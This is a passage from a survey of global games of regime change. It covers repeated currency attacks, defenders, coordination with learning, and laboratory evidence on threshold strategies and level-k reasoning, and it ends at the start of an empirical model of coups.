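Lukyanov also warns that intervention may be a "signal of fear" that invites attack. This can't explain the losses just described, since nobody attacks after the expected intervention in any of the equilibria compared. The warning applies to the equilibrium in which the bank never intervenes because doing so would invite attack.

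Governments can also try to directly influence what people believe about them. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025), a regime and an opposition leader both know θ and can spend resources to shift citizens' signals. A regime close to collapse stays silent because barely surviving is worth almost nothing to it, while the opposition keeps communicating because it gains a fixed benefit if the regime falls. Citizens take their signals at face value, so neither side has to worry that its propaganda will reveal what it knows.

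### A defender whom nobody sees

A defender can bring back multiple equilibria without revealing any information. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) adds a large investor that wants the currency to survive and can pay to offset part of the attack. The investor has a private signal and responds to the attack it expects, acting at the same time as the speculators, who can't see what it does.

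In the model of Corsetti and colleagues, the large trader also moves without being observed, and the equilibrium is unique. But that trader joins the attack whenever his signal is low enough, while a defender acts only at intermediate signals, because a very weak currency cannot be saved and a strong one survives without help.

Lukyanov and Yosifov prove that, for one set of parameters, the game has exactly three equilibria in which the speculators use threshold strategies. The defender can offset selling equal to 80 percent of the speculators' total, and it defends if it thinks the chance that defending will decide the outcome is above 71 percent. This capacity lets it save a currency with θ somewhat below 0, which would otherwise fall even without an attack.

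| Speculators attack on signals below | Defender's highest chance of deciding the outcome | Defender acts on signals between | Chance that a currency with θ = −0.3 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.94 | 84% | −0.49 and −0.13 | 58% |
| −0.56 | 72% | −0.24 and −0.16 | 12% |
| −0.41 | 68% | Never | 0% |

When speculators are cautious, the size of the attack changes slowly with θ near the point of collapse, so the same defence can save the currency over a wider range of θ. Defending is then worthwhile more often, which justifies the speculators' caution. If they are bolder, the range shrinks and the defender gives up, which makes it reasonable for them to attack more boldly.

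Attacking is unusually costly in this example, so speculators need to be about 92 percent sure of success before they attack. The three equilibria still exist after small changes in the parameters, but the example doesn't show that they are common. If the cost of defence exceeds the greatest possible chance that it will matter, here 93 percent, the defender never acts and the threshold equilibrium is unique again.

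### Why the first mover's motives matter

Kyriazis and Lou point out that the leader in their model wants what the followers want, whereas the policymaker in Angeletos and colleagues' model wants to stop the agents who are watching. This difference matters when the audience ignores the first mover.

Followers can't ignore a leader in equilibrium. Even if they did, he would still invest in easy projects, because enough of them would join based on their own signals. He invests only when he expects to gain, so his investment is good news, and followers who ignored it would be making a mistake they could see. Speculators, however, can ignore a central bank in equilibrium. A bank that is ignored has no reason to make a costly intervention, so it does nothing, and the speculators' view of what an intervention would mean is never tested. Heeding the bank is also an equilibrium, at any of a range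 of levels.

However, shared interests don't remove every doubt. The leader can prove that the project is feasible, but when the followers already know this from accurate signals of their own, they are unsure only about what the other followers will do, and his move can't resolve that doubt.

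## Trying again after a failed attempt

Speculators who fail to break a currency can attack it again a month later, and citizens who stay at home during one uprising may join the next. In the models of delay, the group had only one attempt, even if its members joined at different times. When a group can make several attempts, the outcome depends on how each attempt affects the next. A failed attack may affect the next one only through the news that it failed, but in other cases earlier commitments still count, or the last turnout affects the next payoff.

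### The news that the regime survived

In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) let a large group attack a currency, a bank or a dictator in any number of periods. The payoffs have the success-or-failure form, and θ, the share who must attack in the same period for the regime to fall, never changes. If too few attack, the attackers lose c and everyone can try again. Agents see that the regime has survived but not how many attacked, and each gets a new private signal of θ every period.

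Suppose c is 0.3 and each signal has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agents share a normal prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they initially see a 50 percent chance that the currency can withstand an attack by everyone. The first period is the one-stage game. Its precision ratio is 2.0, which is low enough for a single equilibrium, and the success threshold θ₁ is 0.19. If the difficulty is 0.45, 8 percent of agents attack and the currency survives.

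Once the currency has survived the first attack, everyone knows that θ is above 0.19. In the first period, an agent with a low enough signal would have attacked even if she expected to be alone, because θ might have been below 0. Now that agents know it isn't, no signal makes attacking dominant. So from the second period on, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again.

To see whether a second attack is also possible, let F(θ) be the probability that an agent's prior and private signals give to difficulties up to θ. As before, F is a normal distribution whose mean is a precision-weighted average of the prior mean and her private estimate, which is the average of her signals. If the second attack succeeds up to a threshold θ₂, it works only when θ lies between θ₁ and θ₂. The agent at the cutoff is indifferent when

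[F(θ₂) − F(θ₁)] / [1 − F(θ₁)] = c

In the one-stage game, the condition was F(θ*) = c. The other equation requires that just enough agents attack at the threshold. It is the same as before, except that σ is now the standard deviation of the error in an agent's private estimate.

With four signals, for example, σ is 0.25. If θ₂ is 0.52, the agent at the cutoff has a private estimate of 0.53. Before accounting for the currency's survival, she sees a 32 percent chance that the difficulty is at most 0.52, including about 3 percent that it is at most 0.19. The currency's survival rules out difficulties up to 0.19, so removing that 3 percent from both the favourable cases and the total leaves a 30 percent chance of success. This equals the cost of attacking, so an attack with this threshold is an equilibrium in the fourth period.

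It is not the only one. The table gives the same agent's chance of success for other thresholds that the group might be expected to reach:

| Threshold θ₂ | Ignoring the currency's survival | Knowing that it survived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47% | 17% |
| 0.38 | 39% | 30% |
| 0.45 | 35% | 31% |
| 0.52 | 32% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 28% | 27% |

The middle column falls steadily, so it passes 30 percent only once, and the one-stage game has one equilibrium. The last column rises and then falls. An attack with a very low threshold can't succeed, because it would bring down only currencies that have already fallen. If the threshold is very high, success takes more attackers than the agent at the cutoff expects. The chance of success equals 30 percent at two thresholds in between, 0.38 and 0.52. It is also possible that nobody attacks, so the fourth period has three possible outcomes.

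The usual test for uniqueness does not predict this. By the fourth period the precision ratio has fallen to 1.0, so a one-stage game with the same signals would be even further from having several equilibria. The difference arises because the news of survival is public and removes one of the two dominance regions. Angeletos and colleagues regard the equilibrium with threshold 0.38 as unstable, because a slightly larger attack would encourage still more agents to join. The other two outcomes are stable.

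### Why quiet periods alternate with crises

If agents learned only that the currency had survived, there would be no further attacks, because they would know it had withstood the most aggressive attack their signals could support. With new private signals, agents know θ more precisely, so they rely less on the news of survival and on the prior, which in this example discouraged attacks.

| Signals per agent | Threshold if nobody had attacked before | Possible thresholds of a second attack |
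|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | None |
| 3 | 0.52 | None |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.38 or 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.28 or 0.61 |

Nobody attacks in the second and third periods in any equilibrium. In the fourth, one more signal makes a large attack possible, although nothing about the currency has changed. If agents choose the bolder attack, 63 percent of them attack when the difficulty θ is 0.45, and the currency falls. When θ is 0.6, 39 percent attack and the currency survives. Everyone then knows that θ is above 0.52, and a third attack is impossible until about the 35th period. Angeletos and colleagues distinguish phases of tranquillity, when no attack can happen, from phases of distress, when an attack can happen but doesn't have to.

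The more aggressive a failed attack, the stronger agents infer the currency to be, and the more they have to learn before they can attack again. Agents encourage each other to attack within a single period, but an aggressive attack that fails discourages later ones.

All of this requires a discouraging prior. As signals accumulate, the threshold of the one-stage game approaches 1 − c, which is 0.70 here. If the prior mean is above about 0.81, the first threshold is below 0.70, and there are equilibria with any number of further attacks. If the mean is lower, agents start boldly and would become more cautious as they learned, even without the news of survival. With a prior mean of 0.7, for example, the first attack brings down every currency with a difficulty up to 0.85. Nobody ever attacks again, and this is the only equilibrium. (For costs of attacking above 1/2, there can be an intermediate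 range of prior means in which only a limited number of attacks is possible.)

Angeletos and colleagues conclude that economic conditions may predict whether a currency eventually falls but not when attacks occur. In the example, this is true of currencies with a difficulty above 0.70, which survive in every equilibrium, however often speculators attack them. If everyone knew θ, those between 0.70 and 1 could fall. For currencies between 0.19 and 0.70, conditions do not determine even the eventual outcome, because speculators may or may not attack again.

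A central bank could prevent an attack by making it more expensive. Raising c to 0.31 is enough in the fourth period, since the agent at the cutoff never puts the chance of success above that. If the bank waits until the eighth period, and nobody has attacked by then, it needs to raise c to 0.39. As speculators learn more, the defence may become too expensive to continue, so the bank may only have postponed the crisis. This calculation also assumes that speculators infer nothing from the higher cost, which may be unrealistic if the bank knows θ.

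### Other news between attempts

Public news makes multiple equilibria more common. If agents also see a public signal in every period, an encouraging enough signal can make a new attack possible whatever the prior mean. It is still an equilibrium for no one to attack after the first period, so Angeletos and colleagues find several equilibria for every prior and every level of precision.

Agents can also receive noisy signals of how many took part in the last attack. After a failed attack, they then have both the bad news that the currency survived and new information about θ. That information can make another attack possible immediately, even if no other signals arrive.

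The number of equilibria in the second period depends on how clearly survival rules out weak regimes. If an unobserved shock changes the number of attackers needed in each period, a weak currency may have survived by luck, and an agent with very low signals may want to attack again even if she expects to be alone. With shocks of a given size, the second period has a single equilibrium if private signals are precise enough. But if the shocks are small, moderately precise signals still allow several equilibria, close to those of the model without shocks. Better private information can therefore first create multiple equilibria and then remove them.

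News of survival can also make the outcome unique if it arrives often enough. In *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, Basak and Zhou (2020) let agents decide one after another whether to attack, while a public test regularly shows whether the regime has survived. When the tests are frequent enough, there is only one equilibrium in cutoff strategies, and in it no agent attacks after the regime has passed its latest test. A borrower can use this result by spreading out repayment dates, so that only a few lenders decide between one test and the next. In the currency game, by contrast, the whole group could attack again after each piece of good news.

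In these models each agent either has all the private information she will need or keeps receiving more. Huang (2011), in *Coordination and Social Learning*, studies agents who must learn from other people's actions instead. Two new players arrive in every period, see all past moves and get one private signal each. A weak regime falls if either player attacks, a medium one falls only if both attack at once, and a strong one never falls.

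After a lone attack has failed, everyone knows that the regime isn't weak, so success requires two attackers. If the record of past moves is discouraging enough, even a player with an excellent signal holds back, because she can't be confident that the other player's signal is equally good. The next pair learns nothing from seeing that nobody attacked, since nobody would have attacked on any signal, and they also hold back. A medium regime can therefore survive forever. Huang then lets each new player inherit the private signals of one line of predecessors. Apart from trivial equilibria, a medium regime now falls almost surely, because the players' private information eventually outweighs the public record.

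### Commitments that still count later

Private learning was also enough for efficient coordination in the two-investor game of Dasgupta and colleagues, where each investor can join once, in any of many rounds. An investment made in the third round still counts in the ninetieth, whereas attackers who fail to break a currency have to assemble again. Dasgupta and colleagues have in mind foreign companies entering a newly opened economy, which needs enough of them to arrive within a few years, though they need not arrive in the same week.

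Changing only the rule for success isolates the effect of this assumption. Suppose a project that needs both investors succeeds only if both invest in the last round. Their signals may be almost exact by then, but nearly all such projects still fail if staying out is risk-dominant, because the last round is a one-stage global game. The outcome is similar if the investors can choose the round but must both choose the same one.

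The two rules require different beliefs about the other investor. In the earlier example, the chance that the other was confident enough to join could be as low as 3 percent in a given round, but it was 99 percent over the whole game. When investments last, an investor can rely on the 99 percent figure, because she doesn't need to know when the other will become confident or whether it has already happened.

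Dasgupta and colleagues' weaker form of common p-belief is much easier to reach than the ordinary form because, in a long game, a player who is confident can count on the other to become confident at some point. Extra layers of belief therefore require hardly anything more, whereas in a single round each layer requires a better signal than the one before.

If the game has many rounds and all the signals become very precise, both investors join feasible projects in the first round, so efficiency does not require a long wait. The later rounds matter because each investor knows that the other could still join in one of them.

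The published version, *Dynamic coordination with individual learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2012), extends the result to other ways in which payoffs may depend on timing. In long enough games, players invest whenever investing isn't dominated, if their payoffs don't fall too much when they invest at different times. Under other conditions on timing, they play the risk-dominant action, as they would in a single stage.

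### When the last turnout affects the next payoff

Between these two cases, an action's effect may last for a while but not permanently. For instance, when speculators sell a currency, the central bank has smaller reserves the next day, even if the speculators then change their minds. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) studies a large group whose members can change their actions freely in every period. An agent who acts receives the share of agents who acted in the previous period, minus θ. (The paper's θ has the opposite sign.) Everyone knows the initial share, s₀, which can represent a sudden shock. Agents don't see later shares and have to infer them from their private signals of θ.

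In the first period an agent acts if her estimate of the difficulty is below s₀, so the first cutoff x₁ equals s₀. Let σₜ be the standard deviation of her belief about θ after t periods. An agent in a later period whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff xₜ must expect a share xₜ to have acted in the previous period. This gives

xₜ₋₁ − xₜ = √(σₜ₋₁² + σₜ²) × Φ⁻¹(xₜ)

The right-hand side is positive when xₜ is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. So in every period the cutoff moves towards 1/2, where the risk-dominant action changes. Each step is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, so if agents learn very quickly, the steps shrink too fast for the cutoff ever to reach 1/2.

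Koh and colleagues express the dividing line in terms of precision, 1/σₜ². They assume that private information eventually becomes exact and that s₀ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

- If, for some ε > 0, precision eventually stays below a constant multiple of t²⁻ᵋ, everyone ends up playing the risk-dominant action at almost every difficulty.
- If, for some ε > 0, precision eventually stays above a constant multiple of t²⁺ᵋ, there is a range of difficulties at which everyone ends up playing the other action. (This requires an s₀ other than 1/2, since the cutoff would otherwise start at 1/2 and stay there.)

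The theorem doesn't cover precision that grows at exactly the rate t², but the result for that case follows from the equation for the cutoff. As long as the cutoff is some distance from 1/2, each step is at least a fixed multiple of σₜ. The cutoff must therefore reach 1/2 if the sum σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + … is infinite. When precision grows as t², this sum is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so the risk-dominant action still prevails.

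If agents receive one equally precise signal per period, precision grows in proportion to t, which is slow in this sense. Learning is fast if each agent meets a random stranger every period and they tell each other everything they know, because precision then doubles each time. To compare the two cases, suppose 75 percent of speculators attack at first, the difficulty is 0.6, and the first signal has a standard deviation of 0.05. Staying out is risk-dominant at that difficulty.

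| Period | Cutoff, one new signal each period | Share acting | Cutoff, precision doubles | Share acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | over 99% | 0.75 | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.66 | over 99% | 0.67 | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 85% | 0.65 | over 99% |
| 15 | 0.59 | 24% | 0.65 | over 99% |
| 20 | 0.57 | 1% | 0.65 | over 99% |

With slow learning, the attack dies out whatever the initial turnout. With fast learning, the cutoff stops at about 0.65 and the attack continues, because the speculators soon know θ so precisely that almost all of them are sure what the others did in the previous period, and they do the same. Fast learning can also preserve low initial turnout. If only 25 percent join a worthwhile project at first and its difficulty is 0.4, everyone eventually joins when learning is slow, but nobody ends up participating when it is fast.

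Early information has the most influence because the steps are largest at the start. If the most precise signals come in the first periods, the cutoff stops further from 1/2. If agents instead receive only one signal, at the start, the cutoff goes all the way to 1/2. Each period then works like one round of elimination in the one-stage game, except that agents respond to the previous period's behaviour instead of reasoning through the rounds in advance.

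These results depend on the lag. If the payoff depended on current turnout, Koh and colleagues' agents would end up with the risk-dominant action at any speed of learning. The agents' ability to withdraw also matters. With one equally precise signal per period, these agents end up with the risk-dominant action, while Dasgupta and colleagues' two investors coordinate efficiently. The investors can't take their money back, so they need to become confident only once. Koh and colleagues' agents have to decide again every period, and each small loss of confidence in the others lowers the next turnout. In the currency game, the same stream of signals can support several equilibria because past attacks do no lasting damage and their failure is public knowledge.

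Slow learning can still produce sudden changes. In the table, over 99 percent of agents attack in the fifth period, but only 1 percent do in the twentieth. With more exact signals, the high turnout lasts longer and then collapses more abruptly, because nearly everyone's estimate is close to the true difficulty when the cutoff passes it. A sudden collapse can happen without public news or a switch between equilibria, since this model has only one equilibrium and its agents receive no public news after the start.

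## What laboratory experiments show

The theory of global games predicts that people switch actions at a cutoff signal and where that cutoff lies. Its explanation is that a person at the cutoff can't tell how her signal ranks among the others. Experiments have to test these claims separately, because people could use cutoffs other than the predicted ones, or use the predicted ones for some other reason.

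### Whether people use thresholds

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, tested the currency attack in the laboratory and found only small differences between people who knew how difficult the attack was and people who had private signals. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002), gives the full design and results for 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15.

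In each of 16 rounds, the students made ten choices between a safe payment and a risky option. The safe payment was 20 points in one half of a session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid a prize, drawn at random between 10 and 90 points, if enough people chose it, and nothing otherwise. Larger prizes were also easier to win. In most sessions, the number of people required was (80 − prize)/4, rounded up. A prize of 40 required ten of the 15 students, a difficulty of 0.67, and a prize of 60 required only five. A group with a lower cutoff prize is bolder because it takes on harder projects.

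In 13 sessions, every participant saw the value of the prize. In the other 12, each participant saw only a private number within 10 points of that value. The instructions never mentioned currencies or attacks.

A participant's choices in a round fit a threshold if every prize (or signal) at which she took the risk was higher than every one at which she played safe. On average, 92 percent of first-time participants chose this way and made no dominated choices, and the figure was similar with and without private signals. About 11 people in each group did so in the first round, and at least 13 did in each of the last four rounds. The ten prizes appeared on the screen in random order, so participants could not pick up the idea of a threshold from the order.

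This is weak evidence for the theory, because people can arrive at a threshold without reasoning through rounds of elimination. Heinemann and colleagues point out that a threshold is the best reply even for someone who expects the others to choose at random. They add that, in other experiments, people rarely reason through more than three layers of beliefs about beliefs.

### Where the cutoff lies

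The position of the cutoff is a harder test. For the sessions with the formula above, predicted and observed cutoff prizes were:

| | Safe payment of 20 | Safe payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Observed, everyone sees the prize | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Observed, private signals | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Predicted, private signals | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Predicted, vanishing noise | 44.0 | 64.0 |
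| Most cautious equilibrium | 76.0 | 76.0 |

The observed figures are the prizes at which groups began to succeed. The prediction of 44 comes from the uniform rank belief, under which a player thinks that any number of the other 14 players, from 0 to 14, is equally likely to take the risk. At a prize of 44, the project needs nine people, so a player who takes the risk needs at least eight others to join her. Her chance of that is 7 in 15, which makes the risky option worth 20.5 points on average. Just below 44, the project needs a tenth person and the average drops to 17.6, less than the safe payment.

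With a safe payment of 20, individual cutoffs under private signals averaged 42.0, almost exactly the equilibrium value. With a safe payment of 50, they averaged 57.0, below the equilibrium value of 66.0. People tried for prizes that needed six participants, although in equilibrium they would have tried only for those that needed four or fewer.

The theory was better at predicting how cutoffs change. Groups became more cautious when the safe payment rose or when success required more people, and these two factors explain 82 percent of the variation in cutoffs. Payoff dominance can't account for the second effect, because its prediction does not depend on how many people are needed.

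When everyone saw the prize, any cutoff between the payoff-dominant and the most cautious one was an equilibrium. Yet groups settled in a narrow part of that range, and their cutoffs varied no more from session to session than those of groups with private signals. They also coordinated better, with a single prize value separating all failures from all successes in 24 of 26 half-sessions, compared with 9 of 24 under private signals. Public information made groups slightly bolder, lowering the cutoff by about 2.5 points.

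Past experience also affected the cutoff. When the safe payment was 20, groups that had started with a payment of 50 had a cutoff about 5 points lower than groups that had started with 20. One explanation Heinemann and colleagues offer is that success at easier tasks made people trust the group more. A theory with one equilibrium for each set of payoffs cannot explain this effect.

Other experiments found different cutoffs. In two-person games with only five possible states, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found that players converged to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but this was also the most cautious choice, so the result doesn't show whether risk dominance or caution guided them. Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018), in *When less information is good enough*, compared public and private signals in stag hunts, which are coordination games with a safe and a risky action, and found that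 play approached payoff dominance under both. They suspect that this reflects peculiarities of their set-up more than any general superiority of payoff dominance.

Rigos (2022) found that a small change in what players see can shift the outcome of a two-player investment game. The change led players either to adjust their probability of investing gradually as conditions improved or to switch abruptly at some point. Those who adjusted gradually behaved on average as in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the only equilibrium for such strategies. Those who switched abruptly came closer to payoff dominance. Theory allows several equilibria in the abrupt case, but Rigos found no support for them. The two cases differ much as noisy signals and exact answers do in the models of information choice. A partner who adjusts gradually is hard to predict near the point of indifference, even if both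 players know the conditions exactly.

### Equilibrium or a rule of thumb

Morris and Shin suggested that people could reach the equilibrium action without long chains of reasoning, by treating every possible share of other players joining as equally likely. When all players have the same payoffs, this rule and the equilibrium lead to the same action as the noise vanishes, so experiments with identical payoffs can't distinguish between them. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, separates them by giving players different payoffs.

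Suppose Anna will act if she is at least 30 percent sure that Ben will, while Ben needs to be 60 percent sure of Anna. If each thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of acting, Anna acts and Ben stays out. In a global game with vanishing noise, both act. Ben uses a slightly stricter cutoff than Anna, so at his cutoff he thinks she is more likely than not to act. The chances that they assign to each other acting at their cutoffs always add up to 1, and both act whenever the chances they need add up to less than 1, as they do here (0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9). To work this out, however, Ben has to think about Anna's payoffs as well as his own.

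Heinemann found that simple models of limited reasoning and the best reply to the uniform guess both predicted people's choices better than the global-game solution did. The global-game solution failed to predict even the direction in which behaviour changed when payoffs changed. The theory's success in symmetric games may therefore come from a rule of thumb that happens to give the same predictions.

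The uniform guess doesn't describe behavior exactly either. In the 2002 data, when everyone saw the prize, the cutoffs fitted a more optimistic belief, that each other person takes the risk with probability 2/3. This belief implies cutoffs of 40 and 52, close to the observed 40.5 and 52.8. But Heinemann and colleagues chose 2/3 after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that this isn't a fair test.

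### Noisier signals and limited reasoning

Another way to test the reasoning behind the cutoff is to vary the noise. Helland, Iachan and colleagues did this in *Information quality and regime change*. They repeated the game with a safe payment of 20 and 160 students in groups of ten. Private signals were within 10 points of the prize in half of the groups and within 20 in the other half.

In this game, as in Iachan and Nenov's currency attacks, theory predicts that more noise makes people bolder. The students did the opposite:

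| Error in private signals | Predicted cutoff prize | Average cutoff, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 points | 41.4 | 37.1 |
| Up to 20 points | 37.8 | 42.8 |

With only eight groups in each condition, the evidence that noise made people more cautious is modest (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test). The evidence against the predicted difference is stronger (p = 0.03). The two sets of cutoffs moved closer together in later rounds.

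Helland and colleagues explain the reversal with level-k thinking, a model in which people reason through only a few steps. A level-1 player best-replies to an imagined crowd that doesn't reason, a level-2 player best-replies to level-1 players, and so on. If the imagined crowd always takes the risk, level-1 players take it whenever their signals are above a low cutoff, about 21 to 22. A level-2 player wants to take the risk when they do, but she has to judge whether their signals are above that cutoff. When signals are noisy she is less sure, so her cutoff rises from 34 to 43.

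In their estimates, 22 percent of players are level 1, 56 percent are level 2 and 22 percent play the equilibrium. This mixture reproduces the reversal, but the result depends on assuming that players imagine a bold crowd and dislike risk. If players are assumed to be risk-neutral, the estimated share of equilibrium players is 71 percent. Even in the preferred version, 94 percent of decisions come from a noisy rule that favours the better-paying option, and 6 percent follow a type's strategy exactly. The estimates show that limited reasoning could produce the reversal, but they don't establish that it did. Terri Kneeland had earlier found that a level-k model fitted the data of Heinemann and colleagues better than full rationality.

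In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino find a larger reversal when people choose their own information. They put 104 students into fixed pairs for 50 rounds. Investing cost 18 points and paid a random return if both partners invested. Returns averaged 50 points, and a student who invested alone still received the return if it was 100 or more. Before each decision, students bought one of six private signals about the return. Standard errors ranged from 1 point for the most expensive signal, at 6 points, to 20 points for the cheapest, at 1 point.

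In equilibrium, both partners buy the signal with a standard error of 10, for 2 points, and invest when it is above 28.3. This was the most popular choice, but it accounted for only 35 percent of purchases in the last 25 rounds. Most students had a favourite level of precision and stayed with it. The results below are for pairs whose members settled on similar levels, when they chose their actions after seeing their signals:

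| Standard error of chosen signals | Predicted cutoff return | Estimated cutoff return | Both invested, when the return was between 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 34 to 35 | 18 | 74% |
| 6 or 10 | 28 to 32 | 26 | 60% |
| 16 or 20 | 19 to 23 | 58 | 15% |

The best-informed pairs invested almost as soon as joint investment became profitable, while the worst-informed passed up many good opportunities. Every student who favoured one of the three most precise signals used a threshold strategy. Of those who favoured the least precise signal, 22 percent never invested.

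Better information may not have caused all the extra boldness. Szkup and Trevino argue that people who want to take the risk buy good signals, while those who plan to play safe save their money. In an earlier experiment they had assigned precision instead of selling it, and people with precise signals were still bolder than predicted, but the differences were smaller. The extreme groups were also small, with seven pairs at the highest precision and five at the lowest, counting those who stated their cutoffs in advance. In that second version, badly informed pairs had a cutoff of 31, not significantly different from the prediction.

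The two research teams disagree about the cause. Szkup and Trevino think that people who are unsure about the return also become more pessimistic about their partners, and they argue that level-k thinking can't explain their earlier results. Either account would matter for the models of delay, because their predictions of how noise affects the first-stage cutoff depend on people responding to noise as they would in equilibrium.

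### Repeated attacks and the choice of when to act

Shurchkov (2012), in *Coordination and learning in dynamic global games*, tested a two-stage version of the repeated currency attack. In the first stage, people attacked more than the theory predicts, apparently because they expected others to attack rather than because they enjoyed attacking. They became less aggressive after a failed attack, but more aggressive again when they then received new, more precise information.

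Both changes go in the direction that Angeletos and colleagues predicted. In their model, however, nobody attacks again if the only news is that the currency has survived, whereas the experiment shows only a decline in aggression. Two stages are also too few to show whether long quiet periods alternate with crises.

In a related experiment, reported in *Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games* (Shurchkov, 2016), an outsider with no information made an announcement. Where theory allows several equilibria, the announcement significantly changed the chance of a successful attack. So a message with no information about the difficulty can change how groups behave, even though groups left to themselves tend to settle on similar cutoffs.

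People can also watch and respond to each other continuously. In *Speculative Attacks*, a continuous-time experiment by Cheung and Friedman, attacks succeeded in 233 of 344 possible cases. Success was more common when speculators could see either the total position against the currency or the state of the economy, and when one speculator was larger than the rest. The last result agrees with the general message of Corsetti and colleagues' model, although people in the experiment could act at any moment and those in the model act at two dates.

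*The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information* (Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman, 2014) reports the experiment closest to Dasgupta's question. Two players with private information about an investment choose when to decide. In equilibrium, a player with good enough news invests at once, which may bring in a partner who would otherwise have stayed out. The early investment reveals good news about the project and removes the partner's doubt about what the first player will do.

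An earlier version, *The Effect of Endogenous Timing on Coordination Under Asymmetric Information* (Brindisi and Hyndman, 2011), reports that people were significantly better off when they could choose when to act than when both had to decide simultaneously, as theory predicted. What they learned about the project influenced them more than no longer being unsure about their partner. This supports the claim that learning makes delay useful. But with two players, once one invests early, the other has nobody else's decision to guess. In a larger group, those who waited must still guess what the others who waited will do, and this experiment can't show how well they would do so.

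### Waiting as a sign of good intentions

Jin and colleagues study that problem in groups of four, with no uncertainty about payoffs. Acting pays 55 points if all four act and 5 if anyone doesn't, while playing safe always pays 45. Waiting is free. In their main experiment, playing safe at the first stage is final, and anyone who waits learns whether somebody has played safe, then chooses whether to act or play safe.

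Their argument uses forward induction, which means interpreting a player's earlier choice as evidence of what she intends to do next. It eliminates plans in three rounds:

1. Nobody should act after someone has played safe, because the project has already failed. This removes every plan that involves doing so.
2. A player could wait and then play safe whatever happened. This pays her 45, the same as playing safe at once, but it might mislead others into acting and leave them with 5. If she would rather not hurt others when it costs her nothing to avoid it, she drops this plan.
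3. Two plans remain, which are to play safe at once, or to wait and act if everyone else waited too. The second never pays less, and it pays 55 if the others also follow it. So everyone waits, and then everyone acts.

Ordinary equilibrium reasoning doesn't guarantee this outcome, because even among players with this mild concern for others, there is an equilibrium in which everyone waits and then plays safe.

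In groups of four that stayed together for 15 rounds, all four members acted 14 percent of the time without the option to wait and more than 60 percent of the time with it. The average payoff rose from 42.4 to 49.6. In every round, more than 70 percent of people chose the plan that survives elimination.

The option to wait helped less when groups changed every round. It raised the success rate by about 17 percentage points, from 0.6 percent. Most people still followed the predicted plan, but the project needed all four members of a group. If two-thirds of people follow the plan independently, all four do so only about 20 percent of the time. The average payoff was 43.7, less than these groups would have earned if everyone had played safe.

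Jin and colleagues also tested why people behaved this way. After the games with changing groups, they asked people to choose between two allocations that gave the chooser the same amount but gave a stranger either 15 points or 5, and to predict another person's choice. Of 160 people who had been able to wait, 144 chose the generous allocation and expected others to do the same. They followed the predicted plan 68 percent of the time. Six people chose generously but expected others not to, and they mostly played safe at once, as the argument implies. Eight neither chose generously nor expected others to, and their most common plan was to wait and then play safe. The last two groups are tiny, but the explanation fits the pattern better than a general liking for waiting does.

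Which action was final made a large difference. The following results come from groups that stayed together and could see how many people had made each choice:

| Choice that is final at the first stage | Change in success rate compared with a single stage | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No first stage | – | 42.2 |
| Acting | +10 points, not significant | 42.6 |
| Neither | +24 points, not significant | 46.4 |
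| Playing safe | +43 points, significant | 48.7 |

Delay therefore favoured the risky, efficient action when the safe action was irreversible. Bank runs have this structure, because a depositor who withdraws is unlikely to return her money during the crisis, while one who waits can still withdraw. In the models of Dasgupta and of Park and colleagues, the risky action is irreversible instead, and under that rule the option to wait brought no clear improvement.

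### Two-stage predictions without a direct test

No experiment appears to have tested the prediction of Dasgupta's model that the success threshold is highest at an intermediate cost of waiting. The effect would be hard to detect because it is small. With c = 0.3 and nearly exact private readings, the waiting cost with the largest effect raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.787, a difference of little more than one person in a group of 15. In the experiment of Heinemann and colleagues, the standard deviation of cutoffs between sessions with a safe payment of 20 was equivalent to about 0.07 on the difficulty scale. By a standard calculation, with that much variation an experiment would need around ten groups at each waiting cost to have an 80 percent chance of finding the difference.

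Two other predictions involve much larger effects. If waiting costs little, telling those who wait only whether the project has already succeeded should sharply reduce coordination. And when early participation is public, the outcome should depend mainly on whether latecomers join projects that still need them. Jin and colleagues found that people were cautious when they couldn't reverse a decision to act, but their project needed every member of the group. A test with projects that need, for example, 60 or 80 percent of the group would show whether latecomers are equally cautious when one person's refusal can't make the project fail.

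## Evidence from coups, financial runs and artificial agents

Outside the laboratory, researchers can observe what plotters or depositors did, but not the signals they received. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, get around this by assuming that the theory is right and finding the parameter values that best fit the historical record of coups.

### A statistical model of coups

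The model treats each country in each year as a separate game with two stages. First, everyone learns b, the gain from joining a successful coup relative to a loss of 1 from joining a failed one. If b is negative, nothing happens. If b is positive, a coup attempt takes place, and potential participants play the standard one-stage game with private signals of the difficulty θ. This second stage differs from those in the models of delay because nobody can wait and watch.

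When signals are almost exact, the coup succeeds at any difficulty up to

θ* = b/(1 + b)

This is the usual threshold of 1 − c, because the cost of joining, c, is 1/(1 + b) when payoffs are scaled so that success returns 1.

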